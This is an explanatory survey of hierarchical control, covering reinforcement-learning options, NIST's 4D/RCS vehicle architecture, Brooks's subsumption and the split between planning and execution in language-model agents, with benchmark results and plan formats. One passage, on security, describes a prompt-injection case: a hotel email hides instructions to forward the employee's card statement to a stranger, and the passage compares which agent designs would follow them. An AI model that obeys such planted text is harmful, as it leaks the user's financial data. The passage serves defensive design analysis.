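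Changing the environment does not reveal whether an agent has separate levels of control either. A tester could open a side door while an agent is walking to see whether it reconsiders its route, but a flat policy with a memory could be just as persistent as an agent that finishes its options. Evidence of separate levels has to come from inside the system, which is one reason for interest in the subgoals that researchers have found inside trained sequence models.

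### How agents learn options

Sutton and colleagues also showed how an agent could learn an option's policy when someone supplies the subgoal. They gave each target hallway a value of 1 and the other exits 0, and the agent learned from random moves how to reach the hallways. It could learn about several options at once, because any step that an option would have taken is evidence about that option, whether or not the option was running. They left open where the subgoals should come from.

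Much of the work before 2025 tried to fill this gap by finding options in recorded behaviour. *DDCO* (2017), for example, learned them from robot demonstrations. The ambiguity of behaviour was an obstacle here too. In *Learning Options via Compression*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) observed that using a separate skill for each complete recording, or for each single step, can reproduce the data perfectly but helps little with a new task. They therefore preferred the skills that gave the shortest description of the recordings, which favours recurring patterns. In their experiments, this led to faster learning of new tasks than fitting the data alone.

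Learned options do not always correspond to subtasks a person would recognise. In one environment in *Iterative Option Discovery for Planning, by Planning* (2023), the learned options improved the agent's search, but the researchers could not easily interpret them. The hierarchy can also disappear during learning. Klissarov and colleagues report that an agent free to interrupt its options while learning them may learn to stop each one after a single step.

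Recent work still uses recorded behaviour. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for the options that make demonstrated behaviour most likely, and labels stretches that belong to none of them "no option". *Intra-Option Fitted Q-Evaluation* (2026) uses data from an agent that had no options to estimate how well a policy over options would perform.

Language models can also supply subgoals, as in *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The survey by Klissarov and colleagues describes MaestroMotif, a system in which a language model writes a description of each option and code for its start and stop conditions. The model also compares pairs of observations and picks the one that better fits the description. The system turns these choices into a reward and uses it to train the option's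 policy by reinforcement learning.

The simplest method, and according to the survey the most widespread in language-model agents, is to describe the subgoal in the model's instructions. The model then serves as the option's policy. In the survey's formal version of this method, the option can start in any state and stops when the model finishes writing, which loses most of the framework's precision about when an option starts and stops. For example, the option "Download the hotel invoice" can start when there is no invoice, and can end because the model wrongly concludes that the download worked.

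Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the task directly, so it is worthwhile mainly when the agent can reuse its options. A badly chosen hierarchy can also rule out good behaviour. For example, a fixed option for opening doors may fail on a door that sticks and needs a push and a jiggle.

### Options as levels of control

An option meets much of the definition of a level of control. Its initiation set limits its scope, and its termination condition gives it a time horizon. Its policy forms a feedback loop by responding to the result of every step. The option-value equation also lets an agent compare decisions on different time scales, which a task network doesn't allow without additional information about costs and probabilities.

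A level, however, is a whole layer of decisions, and the framework has no rule for sorting options into layers. Duration is an unreliable guide because "walk to the door" may take two steps from nearby and twenty from across the room. Depth is also unreliable, as it is in a task network. The formalism is general enough to cover problems very different from choosing a route or a manoeuvre. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), for example, applies it to neural networks that use only some of their parts at a time.

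The options framework does not represent authority or responsibility. Liu and Jing use the term "decision authority", but only for which policy in the hierarchy makes the next choice, not for whether the agent may commit a person to something. In the expense claim, clicking "Submit" is a one-step option like any other click. A designer could restrict its initiation set to states where the employee has given approval, so that the agent cannot submit without it. This would enforce the rule precisely, but someone outside the framework still has to decide who can give approval and who is responsible if the claim is wrong.

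The same is true of interruption. Under the theorem, an agent drops an option when another has a higher value. An instruction from the employee to stop makes a difference only if the designer has built it into the states, the rewards or the termination conditions.

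## How did engineers layer the control of unmanned vehicles?

Engineers working on unmanned military vehicles sorted decisions into layers by planning horizon, from a twentieth of a second to a day. Albus, Huang and colleagues (2002) set out the scheme in *4D/RCS*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Neither task networks nor options come with a rule for sorting decisions into layers.

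4D/RCS is a reference architecture, which specifies the components a system should have, what each one does and how they exchange information. It combines NIST's earlier Real-time Control System (RCS) with a German approach to machine vision called 4-D. NIST developed it for Demo III, a US Army programme that built experimental scout vehicles to drive themselves across country. The 2002 version extends it to a battalion of crewed and uncrewed vehicles.

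### Planning and execution inside one node

The architecture uses the same building block, the node, at every level. A node has four functions. Sensory processing turns sensor signals into estimates of objects and events. World modelling keeps maps and other knowledge up to date and predicts the results of possible actions. Value judgment scores those predictions for cost, risk and benefit. Behaviour generation makes plans and carries them out.

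Behaviour generation contains a planner and one executor for each unit below it, so a section of two vehicles has one planner and two executors. The planner divides the task between the vehicles and drafts a schedule for each. The world model simulates the draft, and value judgment scores the outcome. The planner keeps the draft if it scores higher than the best so far, and repeats the process until its time runs out. It then puts the best plan in a buffer, where the executors can read it.

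The buffer lets the planner and executors run at different speeds. An executor follows the latest plan while the planner works on the next one, so the vehicle doesn't have to stop and wait. Albus and colleagues note that early real-time planners typically caused such pauses.

On each cycle, the executor compares the state that the plan calls for with the state that the world model predicts. In the simplest case, its command is

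*u* = *p* + *k*(*d* − *x*),

where *p* is the planned action, *d* the desired state, *x* the predicted state, and *k* the strength of the correction. If a hill makes the vehicle slower than planned, the second term adds throttle. The first term is there because feedback can come too late. A vehicle takes time to change direction after the steering wheel turns, and an executor that relied on corrections alone could swing from one side to the other. When the difference is negligible, the executor moves on to the next step. When it is too large to correct, the executor starts a prepared emergency action.

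Only the lowest executors move anything physical. Every other executor passes its step down as a task for the planner in the node below. In the report's example, a section commander is an executor of the platoon's plan and the planner for the vehicles in the section.

### The eight levels

The full hierarchy has eight levels. The report presents its figures as illustrations, and a few vary slightly from one part to another.

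| Level | What it coordinates | Planning horizon | New plan every | Fastest reaction by an executor | Map range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion | Companies, with 160 or more vehicles in all | About 24 hours | 2 hours | 20 s | 100 km |
| Company | Platoons, with 40 or more vehicles in all | 5 hours | 25 minutes | 10 s | 30 km |
| Platoon | Sections, with 10 or more vehicles in all | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 5 s | 10 km |
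| Section | A few vehicles | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 2 s | 2 km |
| Vehicle | The subsystems of one vehicle | 1 minute | 5 s | 0.5 s | 500 m |
| Subsystem | One subsystem, such as driving | 5 s | 0.5 s | 0.2 s | 50 m |
| Primitive | Groups of actuators, such as those for steering and speed | 0.5 s | 0.05 s | 0.05 s | 5 m |
| Servo | Single actuators | 0.05 s | 0.005 s | 0.005 s | No map |

Every node has separate modules for planning and execution, and the difference in their speeds grows towards the top of the hierarchy. A battalion's planner makes a new plan every two hours, but its executors can react in 20 seconds, which is 360 times as fast. At the subsystem level the executors are two and a half times as fast as the planner, and at the two lowest levels both run at the same rate.

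### Why every plan has about ten steps

A plan usually has five to ten steps, whether it covers half a second or several hours. Each step becomes a whole task for the level below, so the length of a step roughly sets how far ahead that level plans. This limits the computing each node has to do, because no node needs both a wide view and fine detail. Planners at higher levels face more complicated choices, but they have more time to search for a good plan.

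Levels with longer planning horizons need maps that cover a larger area, because the plan has to fit on the map. At 10 metres per second, a vehicle covers 50 metres in 5 seconds, which is the range of the subsystem map, and 500 metres in 50 seconds, which is the range of the vehicle map. To keep each map at about 64,000 cells, the designers made the cells wider as the range increased, from 4 centimetres at the primitive level to 40 centimetres at the subsystem level and 4 metres at the vehicle level. A helicopter flying close to the ground at 100 metres per second would need maps with ten times the range and cells ten times as wide.

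The pattern fits a single vehicle but breaks down for the military units above it. All four upper maps have 30-metre cells, so a battalion map would have more than ten million cells. At 10 metres per second, a vehicle would travel 6 kilometres during a ten-minute plan, far beyond the edge of a section map.

Albus and colleagues also give a formula for the number of levels, *N*:

*N* ≈ logₖ(*P*ₕ / *P*ₗ),

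where *P*ₕ is the longest horizon, *P*ₗ is the shortest, and *k* is the typical number of steps in a plan. A day is about 1.7 million times as long as a twentieth of a second, so ten-step plans give an *N* of 6.2. The illustrated hierarchy has more levels than that, partly because the horizons near the top grow by factors of only five or six. The formula also strictly counts the gaps between levels, which are one fewer than the levels themselves.

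Three levels could cover the same range, but each horizon would then be about 1,300 times as long as the one below, and a plan would need about 1,300 steps. The number of levels therefore depends on how long a plan the designer will let each node compute. This is a more principled basis for layers than depth in a task network, but it gives no reason to prefer a particular number.

### One order on its way down

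Suppose a platoon receives an order to go to a point two hours away, and a vehicle drives there at a steady 10 metres per second. Albus and colleagues trace such an order through six levels:

1. The platoon planner divides the route into about ten waypoints, roughly ten minutes or 6 kilometres apart.
2. The section planner takes the first of these as its goal and sets waypoints one minute, or 600 metres, apart. It considers features such as buildings, woods and streams.
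3. The vehicle planner sets waypoints 5 seconds, or 50 metres, apart, and considers roads, bushes and gullies.
4. The driving subsystem plans a path around obstacles, with waypoints half a second, or 5 metres, apart.
5. The primitive level plans steering and speed in steps of 50 milliseconds, or 50 centimetres. It makes small corrections to avoid ruts and keeps the vehicle from rolling over.
6. The servo level calculates positions and forces for the steering, brake and throttle every 5 milliseconds, in which time the vehicle moves 5 centimetres.

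Every level receives the same kind of order, which is to reach a given point by a given time. An order can also set how much discretion the level below has by including a tolerance, such as a corridor within which the vehicle is free to manoeuvre.

Each planner is meant to have a new plan ready by the time the vehicle reaches the first waypoint of the old one. The vehicle-level planner, for example, adds a waypoint at the far end of its plan every 5 seconds. The new waypoint may lie beyond the current goal from the section, so every command also includes the next goal. A planner usually needs no more of the higher plan than these two goals. If an action needs more notice, such as switching on a heater that takes longer to warm up than the lower level's horizon, the higher planner must schedule the command in time.

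Value judgment can change the route even when the order stays the same. If enemy contact is likely, it assigns a high penalty to roads and open ground, so the planners choose routes along tree lines or through woods. If contact is unlikely, it gives roads the lowest penalty, and the vehicle drives faster.

### How errors travel up

Suppose a fallen tree blocks the path. The executor in the driving subsystem first tries to correct the vehicle's course. If it can't, it starts an emergency action, such as stopping, which gives the subsystem's planner time to look for another path. The problem passes to the vehicle level only if correction, emergency action and replanning all fail. The vehicle level can then look for a detour on its larger map. If that fails too, the section level may have to change the route. An error that no level can resolve ends the mission, although the system can request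 human help at any level.

This arrangement gives the fastest feedback loop the first chance to fix a problem, but it works only for errors that a node can detect. If the platoon planner chooses the wrong village, the vehicles can drive there perfectly without any lower level detecting an error.

### People and machines in the same hierarchy

Albus and colleagues describe 4D/RCS as a method for vehicles ranging from manually operated to fully autonomous. They modelled its levels on the military chain of command, and either a person or a machine can fill any node. In a crewed scout vehicle, for example, the commander does the work of the vehicle-level node, while in an uncrewed one, software accepts the same kind of orders and does the same job. The diagram of nodes is identical for both, so it cannot show how autonomous a vehicle is. NIST later developed a separate scale for that purpose.

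Every level has an operator interface, so people can also intervene without taking over a node. At the battalion level, a commander can change priorities or move resources. At the vehicle level, an operator can steer through a difficult spot, and at the servo level, a technician can move a single actuator. A person can also use the interface to authorise the use of weapons. Firing is a function of a weapons package, which is below the vehicle level, where plans cover only seconds. As with the "Submit" button in the expense claim, a decision with a very short horizon can be the one that most needs a person's approval.

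In *4-D/RCS*, the first version of the architecture, Albus (1997) expected radio links to carry 20 kilobytes per second or less most of the time, and to be unreliable even at that rate. Because operators could not supervise vehicles constantly over such links, the vehicles needed "supervised autonomy", the ability to accept a mission from a person and carry it out with or without further contact. The same control system was also meant to let a person on board or a remote operator drive the vehicle.

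The 2002 design gives each vehicle a "surrogate chain of command", its own copies of the section, platoon and company nodes. These copies estimate what the vehicle's superiors would order if they were in contact. They also let the vehicle take over a superior's duties if necessary, give human commanders at each level a suitable place to connect, and provide a separate node for each of the longer-term tasks.

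While the radio link works, a human section leader can set the vehicle's goals. When the link fails, the surrogate nodes set the goals, and the vehicle decides up to five hours of its own activity. The vehicle is then much more autonomous, although its modules and connections stay the same.

Albus and colleagues say that the value judgments ensure that vehicles always obey direct orders and, when out of contact, respect their commanders' priorities and rules of engagement. This is better understood as a design goal, because value judgment can enforce a rule only if someone has expressed it correctly as a cost or a limit, and the architecture cannot guarantee that.

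### What NIST and its partners built

By 2002, engineers had spent five years building the architecture into the Demo III vehicles and had completed mainly its lower half. Planning worked at the vehicle level and below, up to about a minute ahead. Albus and colleagues report that very little existed at the section level or above, so most of the surrogate chain of command had been designed but not built.

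Perception also lagged behind planning. The world model was mostly a terrain map with cells labeled as road, grass, water, obstacle and so on. The software did little to group cells into objects, did not represent relationships between objects, and had only begun to handle moving ones. Albus had warned in 1997 that no computer program could yet reason through the complexities of a real battlefield, as the upper levels would have required.

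Lacaze, Murphy and DelGiono, who describe the vehicles' driving controller, report that US Army soldiers thoroughly tested the completed part on scouting scenarios. The soldiers gave high-level commands, and the vehicles planned and replanned their own routes, speed and camera direction. Albus and colleagues call the results a great success, but their conclusion includes no success rates and no comparison with a different architecture. The trials support layered planning up to a minute ahead for driving over rough ground, but they don't show that the same design works for a five-hour mission.

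### Brooks's objection

In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1986) had already criticised the usual practice of arranging a robot's software as a chain that senses, models the world, plans, executes the plan and drives the motors. Engineers have to build every link before the robot can do anything, and changing one link may force changes to its neighbours.

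Brooks proposed layers that each produce a complete behaviour. The lowest makes the robot avoid objects, the next makes it wander, and the third makes it head for distant places that look reachable. A higher layer takes control by replacing signals inside a lower one, a mechanism he called subsumption. If the higher layer is too slow to produce a result, the lower one keeps working, so the robot still avoids obstacles.

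The 1986 design included mapmaking and planning in its higher layers. Brooks later came to reject plans and symbolic world models, according to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), a history and defence of a rival design. Gat describes two problems with the old chain. Planning and modelling take time, and the world may change before they finish, so the robot acts on outdated information. A step may also turn out differently from what the planner expected, and the robot then carries out the later steps in the wrong situation. The second problem often showed up as "running researcher syndrome", in which someone had to chase a robot to press its emergency stop after it took a wrong turn.

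4D/RCS addresses the complaint about speed by having planners look only as far ahead as their level requires and letting executors react between plans. Albus and colleagues disagree with Brooks about world models. They argue that a system that combines sensor readings over time with prior knowledge can behave in more sophisticated ways than one that only reacts to what it senses now. Their design is still vulnerable to the problem he identified, because executors also receive feedback through the world model. If an obstacle is missing from the model, both the planner and the executor may fail to avoid it.

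Early robots provided some evidence for each side. Gat recalls that subsumption robots moved quickly around laboratories while robots with planners were still computing. But the most ambitious of them, Herbert, which collected drink cans in an office, was very unreliable, and Gat found no record of it completing the whole task without a fault. Robots without memory also had trouble with sonar. Sound can bounce off a smooth wall at an angle and never return, so a wall the robot detected a moment ago seems to vanish. A robot that remembers the wall can still avoid it.

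### Three layers based on memory and prediction

Around 1990, at least three research groups independently arrived at a compromise with three layers. Gat argues that the number is not a coincidence, because the layers differ in how they use stored information:

- The controller links sensors directly to motors and stores almost nothing. It runs simple behaviours such as following a wall, and it must be able to detect when one of them has failed.
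- The sequencer remembers the past. It chooses which behaviour the controller should run and responds when things go wrong, but it does not search through possible futures.
- The deliberator makes predictions about the future. It does the slow work, such as planning a route, and the robot may switch behaviours several times before it has an answer.

A robot named Alfred used this design in a 1993 contest, where it had to find a coffee pot in a maze and deliver it. It had a map but not its own position on it. The controller followed a wall, the sequencer recorded each turn, and the deliberator compared the sequence of turns with the map until only one location fitted. Alfred then searched the places where the pot might be. It was the only robot to complete the event, although it couldn't recognise a coffee pot and someone had to tell it when one was near. One person wrote all the contest software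 in three days. Gat attributes this to the sequencer, which handled so many of the complications that a very simple planner was enough.

Gat's layers divide the work differently from the levels of NIST's 4D/RCS. In 4D/RCS every node has memory, prediction, a planner and executors, and the levels differ in planning horizon and scale. Even the servo level plans 50 milliseconds ahead. In Gat's design only the deliberator predicts, so the layers do different kinds of computation. The 4D/RCS levels therefore fit the definition of a level of control more clearly, while Gat's layers are closer to a planner–executor division with the executor split in two.

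The boundaries are also less fixed than they appear. Gat defines "fast" and "slow" relative to how quickly the environment changes, so a planner could in principle run inside the controller if the world changed slowly enough. Alfred's software also departed from the layering in places. Gat would have preferred the sequencer to back the robot away after a collision, but the controller did it because the motors were already under strain and a quick response was important.

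Versions of the architecture differ in whether the deliberator is in charge. In 3T, the deliberator produces plans for the sequencer to carry out. In Gat's version, ATLANTIS, the sequencer is in charge and calls on the deliberator when it needs a plan or the answer to a question.

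## How do language-model agents divide planning from execution, and does it help?

Designers of language-model agents must decide how much an agent should plan before it acts, a question robot builders disagreed about. Most agents follow one of four designs, which differ mainly in when the model plans and what text it reads on each call. All four can therefore run on a single language model.

### Four designs and a missing invoice

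In the earlier claim for a train and a hotel, the hotel's invoice is only on its website. This time the agent must open the hotel's email to find out that it has no attachment.

ReAct, short for "reason and act", is the standard version of the single loop. The model writes a short thought ("I need the train receipt"), chooses an action, such as searching the inbox, and reads the result before writing its next thought. If the agent opens the hotel's email and finds no attachment, it can then decide to try the website.

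*ReWOO* (2023) introduced the opposite approach, "reasoning without observation", in which the model plans everything before it sees any results:

1. A planner reads the task and writes every step, with labels for results that do not exist yet. For example, E1 is the train receipt, E2 is the attachment to the hotel's email, and a later step enters E1 and E2 in the form.
2. A worker runs the steps and stores each result under its label.
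3. A solver reads the plan and the results together and writes the answer.

The design suits questions that need several searches, where a failed search only weakens the answer. It is less suited to the expense claim, because when E2 comes back empty, no model revises the plan before the solver runs. If submitting the form was one of the steps, the claim will already have been filed without the hotel invoice.

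*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains one copy of a model as the planner and another as the executor for tasks on websites. The planner writes a short list of steps, and the executor turns the current step into a click or some typing. After every action, the planner reads the new page along with the earlier plans and actions, and writes a new plan. For example, if the task is to find a hotel invoice and the hotel's email turns out to have no attachment, the new plan can begin with "download the invoice from the hotel's website". The plan also serves as memory, because the executor discards old page text and the planner has to copy anything that matters later, such as the amount on the invoice, into the next plan.

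In an orchestrator–worker system, the orchestrator divides the task into subtasks and gives each one to a worker agent, which usually runs its own ReAct loop. One worker might collect the receipts and another fill in the form. The first worker would find the missing attachment, go to the website, and report only "both receipts saved". Deng and colleagues' HTN-Orchestrate is one such system.

| Design | What the model reads when it plans | What the model reads when it acts |
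|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The whole history | The whole history, in the same call |
| ReWOO | The task and the available tools | One step and the earlier results it needs |
| Plan-and-Act | The task, the current page, and earlier plans and actions | The current plan and page |
| Orchestrator–worker | The task and the workers' reports | One subtask and the worker's own history |

When the same model fills both roles, the differences in what each role reads matter more than the names of the modules. *HELP* (Korchemnyi, Onishchenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot system in which a high-level planner turns "pick up the clothes" into one subtask per garment, and a low-level planner turns each subtask into robot commands. Both planners can use the same model with the same weights, but the first gets six examples of how to break up a request and the second gets five examples of how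 to write commands. The researchers designed this split for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on the robot itself.

### What a designer gains and gives up

Separate contexts can save a lot of reading. If the instructions take up *c* tokens (the word fragments that models process) and each of *n* steps adds *d* more, a ReAct agent reads

*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in total, because it rereads the growing history at every step. With 2,000 tokens of instructions and 1,000 per step, a 20-step job comes to 230,000 tokens. Four workers that take five steps each would read 80,000 between them, plus whatever the orchestrator reads. Providers often charge less for text that a model has just processed, so the saving in money is smaller.

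A designer can also save money by using a strong model as the planner and cheaper ones as executors. *OptAgent* (2026), a study of agents that help run buildings, tried 25 pairings of orchestrator and worker models and found that accuracy depended mainly on the orchestrator. With a strong orchestrator, small workers did about as well as large ones.

Shorter contexts may also make it easier for the model to use the relevant information. A worker that fills in the form does not have to find the hotel's price among twenty emails. A person can also check a plan written before the agent acts, though this is useful only if the agent follows it.

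Planning before reading outside text can also improve security. Suppose the hotel's email contains hidden instructions to forward the employee's card statement to a stranger. A ReAct agent reads those instructions just before it chooses its next action. Under ReWOO the plan already exists, so the email cannot add a step to it, although it can still supply a false amount for the form. A worker with its own loop could still follow the hidden instructions within its subtask. Plan-and-Act loses most of this protection because its planner reads every new page before writing the next plan. The experiments below measure success and cost, so they do not test this benefit.

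Each gain has a matching drawback. If the agent plans before reading the email, the email's contents can make the plan out of date. The worker that reports "both receipts saved" may leave out that the hotel's invoice includes breakfast for a guest, and the orchestrator then has no way to find out. An executor that sees only its own step also inherits the planner's mistakes.

### Untrained planners can make agents worse

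Erdogan and colleagues tested their design on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on test versions of sites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. The planner and executor were both versions of Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 37.0 |
| Untrained | 14.2 | 23.6 |
| Trained, plans once | 29.6 | 43.6 |
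| Trained, replans after every action | 44.2 | 53.9 |

Adding an untrained planner to a trained executor lowered its success rate by 13 percentage points. Erdogan and colleagues attribute this to plans that did not fit the websites and confused the executor. With a trained planner that planned only once, the agent beat the one with no planner by less than seven points, and replanning added another ten. Letting both models reason before answering raised the success rate to 57.6%.

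The table makes the split look somewhat better than it is. The best planners were trained on about 15,000 additional artificial plans, and the agent without a planner had no equivalent extra data, so the comparison mixes the effect of the split with the effect of more training data. WebRL, a single 70-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, scored 49.1%, higher than the trained planner with a fixed plan.

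Other experiments found that prompting a model to plan is not enough. In *HiPER* (2026), before reinforcement learning, a model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 8.3% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, when it used ReAct, and 2.9% when prompted to plan first. After reinforcement learning, the version that planned first did better, by 13 percentage points with one common algorithm.

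*From Coarse to Fine* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with five small models as executors. Plans from an untrained GPT-4o lowered all five models' success rates on familiar types of ALFWorld task. On unfamiliar tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate fell from 75% without a plan to 54% with one. GPT-4o's plans mostly helped in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, so the effect also depends on the task.

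Tan and colleagues then trained a planner to choose how much detail to give. It starts with a coarse plan and can add up to two more detailed versions. For training examples, they generated five three-level plans for each task, had an executor try each plan with only the first level, the first two, and all three, and kept the version with the highest average reward, preferring fewer levels. With this planner, Qwen2.5-7B completed 89% of the unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. It completed 83% with a planner trained to write plans at a single level, so most of the improvement over untrained planning came from training. On unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, letting the planner choose the level of detail changed the average score by about three points at most and slightly lowered it for one executor.

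Training does not guarantee this kind of flexibility. One trained orchestrator in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) relied on resource-intensive debates between agents regardless of the task's difficulty. Debates made up 85% of its choices on a set of science questions and 79% on a set of harder mathematics problems.

### When a complete plan beats acting step by step

A plan made entirely in advance works best if the agent already has all the information it needs. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) used puzzles in which a full description determined the effect of every action. GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the solvable puzzles when it reasoned and then wrote out a complete plan, but only 40% as a ReAct agent. The other three models also did worse as agents, even though an agent could have written the same plan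 and then carried it out. The agents checked the current state before only 7% of their actions. A single impossible action ended an attempt, which favours careful planning, and the puzzles contained no surprises such as a missing attachment. The four models were also older ones that do not reason at length by default.

In *Beyond ReAct* (AAAI 2026), Wei, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested complete plans on tasks that require calls to online services. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to write each plan as a graph, in which an arrow shows that one call needs the result of another. Calls with no arrow between them can run at the same time. GPT-4o carried out the plans.

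On StableToolBench, a benchmark that simulates such services, this pair completed 59.8% of tasks, compared with 48.2% for GPT-4 using ReAct. Wei and colleagues conclude that a better planning strategy can matter more than a more capable model. However, the two systems used different models to act, and the paper does not include a test of GPT-4o alone with ReAct. GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 also outscored the pair, at 70.3% and 66.7%, when they used a method that backs up and tries another route after a failed call.

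The clearer advantage was efficiency. The planned system needed an average of 2.3 rounds of model decisions per task, while GPT-4 with backtracking needed between 6 and 18, depending on the type of task. However, the planner gets only one chance. On a separate set of difficult planning problems, the trained planner's graph matched the reference plan exactly in 32% of cases, compared with 10% for GPT-4o.

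### Does a separate context prevent distraction?

Sompalle (2026) directly tested the claim about distraction in *Decoupling Reasoning from Action*, an ICLR workshop paper. GPT-4o ran as a single agent, as a planner and executor with shared memory, and as a system with a separate planner, executor and memory. Each version attempted 15 tasks while the number of distractors, such as irrelevant tools, rose from 6 to 25.

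All three versions completed every task. With few distractors, the single agent scored higher than the fully divided system on all five quality measures, though three of the differences were less than 0.3 points out of 10. Sompalle suggests that seeing its own earlier calls helped the model reason. The version with shared memory did not come first on any measure.

As distractors increased, the single agent's running time rose from 71 to 231 seconds and the fully divided system's rose from 189 to 260. Sompalle concludes that separation is better at scale because the divided system's time grew more slowly. However, the single agent was still faster with 25 distractors. If both trends continued, the divided system would eventually become faster, but the experiment stopped before that point.

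The limit on how much a model can read at once seems to matter more. *OrchBench* (2026) simulated jobs of different sizes and varied this limit from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. At 16,000, a single agent had to compress its history repeatedly and lost information, so groups of agents did much better. At 128,000, their average advantage in quality shrank from 0.302 to 0.007, and the single agent did better in 82% of cases. Jobs with 100 subtasks were the exception, because they still exceeded the larger limit.

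### Do web agents fail at planning or at execution?

If an agent fails to buy a gift card, a success rate does not show whether it had the wrong plan or clicked the wrong button. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) separated these causes by giving agents plans based on human experts' annotations. The study used 104 tasks on live websites, and a language model judged the results.

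Even with these plans, GPT-5-nano completed only 36% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17%. About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions did not change the page, and about a third of its direct jumps to a web address led to pages that did not exist. Some of these mistakes come from failing to find the right item on the page. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck, at least for these small, inexpensive models.

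Plan-and-Act seems to point the other way. Improving only the planner raised an untrained executor's score from 10% to 44%. The results probably differ because the planner in Plan-and-Act made some decisions that the other study left to the executor. The human plans averaged three subgoals for about seven actions, so the executor had to work out most of the clicks itself. In Plan-and-Act, the planner saw the page after every action and could make the next step almost as specific as a click.

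Aghzal and colleagues also found that a single round of replanning improved success substantially. The revised plans were less similar to the human plans than the originals were, but the agent could complete more of their subgoals because by then it had seen the website. For tasks like these, it makes sense to explore a little before committing to a detailed plan.

### Do stronger models need the split less?

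Newer models can reason at length before they act. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, says this reasoning replaces part of the search that designers used to build around the model. If so, a separate planner should help less as models improve.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared designs on three models from 2026. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by the strongest of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the middle column, the model wrote a plan, then worked through the task in an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in its context. In the last column, conventional software enforced an orchestrator–worker structure.

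| Benchmark | ReAct | ReAct with a written plan | Orchestrator–worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 84.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 38.4 | 36.0 | 44.2 |
| WebArena (websites) | 45.5 | 47.2 | 53.7 |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

Across all three models and four benchmarks, a written plan alone changed success by at most five points in either direction. The orchestrator–worker structure beat plain ReAct for every model on the first three benchmarks. A fourth design did even better on ALFWorld, at 92%, but it carried out several plans separately and kept the best result. An agent can't do that with tasks such as submitting an expense claim, where it can't make several real attempts and keep only the best one.

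These results give mixed support to the idea that stronger models gain less. On the software benchmark, the two weaker models gained 15 and 16 points from the orchestrator–worker structure, while DeepSeek gained 6. But on WebArena, DeepSeek gained slightly more than the others.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 729 office-software tasks. A single agent that wrote and ran its own commands completed 73% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79% with Claude Opus 4.6. These scores show how well a strong model can do without a separate planner, but not whether a planner would have helped.

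The clearest counterexample comes from GPT-5.5, the newest model in any of these comparisons, though no longer among the strongest. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested it on questions about data and found that using an orchestrator with workers instead of a single agent raised accuracy by 37 to 47 points on four benchmarks. On three of them, the single agent had answered at least 89% of the questions without using any tool, and delegating made the system look at the data. Yet forcing the single agent to use a tool first, or to make as many calls as the orchestrated system, recovered only 7% to 37% of the gain, so the structure itself also helped.

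Separating planning from execution may help stronger models less on average, since they can keep more of a task in view and do more of the planning themselves. But a different structure can still correct a capable model's bad habit. The split is most likely to help when a job doesn't fit in the model's context, when the steps are predictable enough to plan in advance, or when a single agent tends to answer before it has investigated. In the expense claim, with two receipts and one surprise, a capable single agent would probably do just as well for less money. An agent that processes a whole company's claims could make better use of workers by assigning one to each employee.

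## How much does a plan leave the executor to decide?

Two agents with the same planner and executor can divide decisions differently, because one plan may specify every click and another only the result. Executor discretion is the set of choices a plan leaves to the executor. It depends partly on the plan's format and partly on whether anything makes the executor follow the plan.

### One step in five formats

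Suppose a planner has reached the hotel expense and wants it entered in the claim with its invoice. The shortest format is a sentence: "Add the hotel to the claim and attach the invoice." A numbered list can instead name a tool on each line, along with its arguments, the values that the tool needs:

```
1. hotel_site.download(booking=4471, save_as="hotel.pdf")
2. expenses.add(category="Lodging", amount=212.00, receipt="hotel.pdf")
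```

A dependency graph, like those in Wei and colleagues' study, uses variables to show which calls need the results of others:

```
E1 = card.find_amount(seller="hotel")
E2 = hotel_site.download(booking=4471)
E3 = expenses.add(category="Lodging", amount=E1, receipt=E2)   (needs E1, E2)
```

A program can have branches for things that might go wrong:

```
file = email.attachment(sender="hotel")
if no file: file = hotel_site.download(booking=4471)
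if no file: stop and ask the employee
expenses.add(category="Lodging", amount=212.00, receipt=file)
```

A symbolic plan describes the step by its preconditions and effects, like a primitive task in a hierarchical task network:

```
enter_expense(hotel)
  before: have_receipt(hotel), outstanding(hotel)
  after:  entered(hotel), not outstanding(hotel)
```

The table shows what each version leaves to the executor.

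| Format | Order | Arguments | Response to failure | When to stop | Room to deviate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Open | Open | Open | When the executor judges that the hotel is in the claim | Wide, because many different actions fit the sentence |
| Numbered list | Fixed | Fixed | Not covered | After the last line | None if a program runs the list; a model may skip or change lines |
| Dependency graph | Open for E1 and E2, which do not need each other | Fixed, or copied from earlier results | Not covered | When every call has returned | As for the list |
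| Program | Fixed within each branch | Fixed, or calculated | Fixed for the failures the planner foresaw | At the end, or at "stop" | As for the list |
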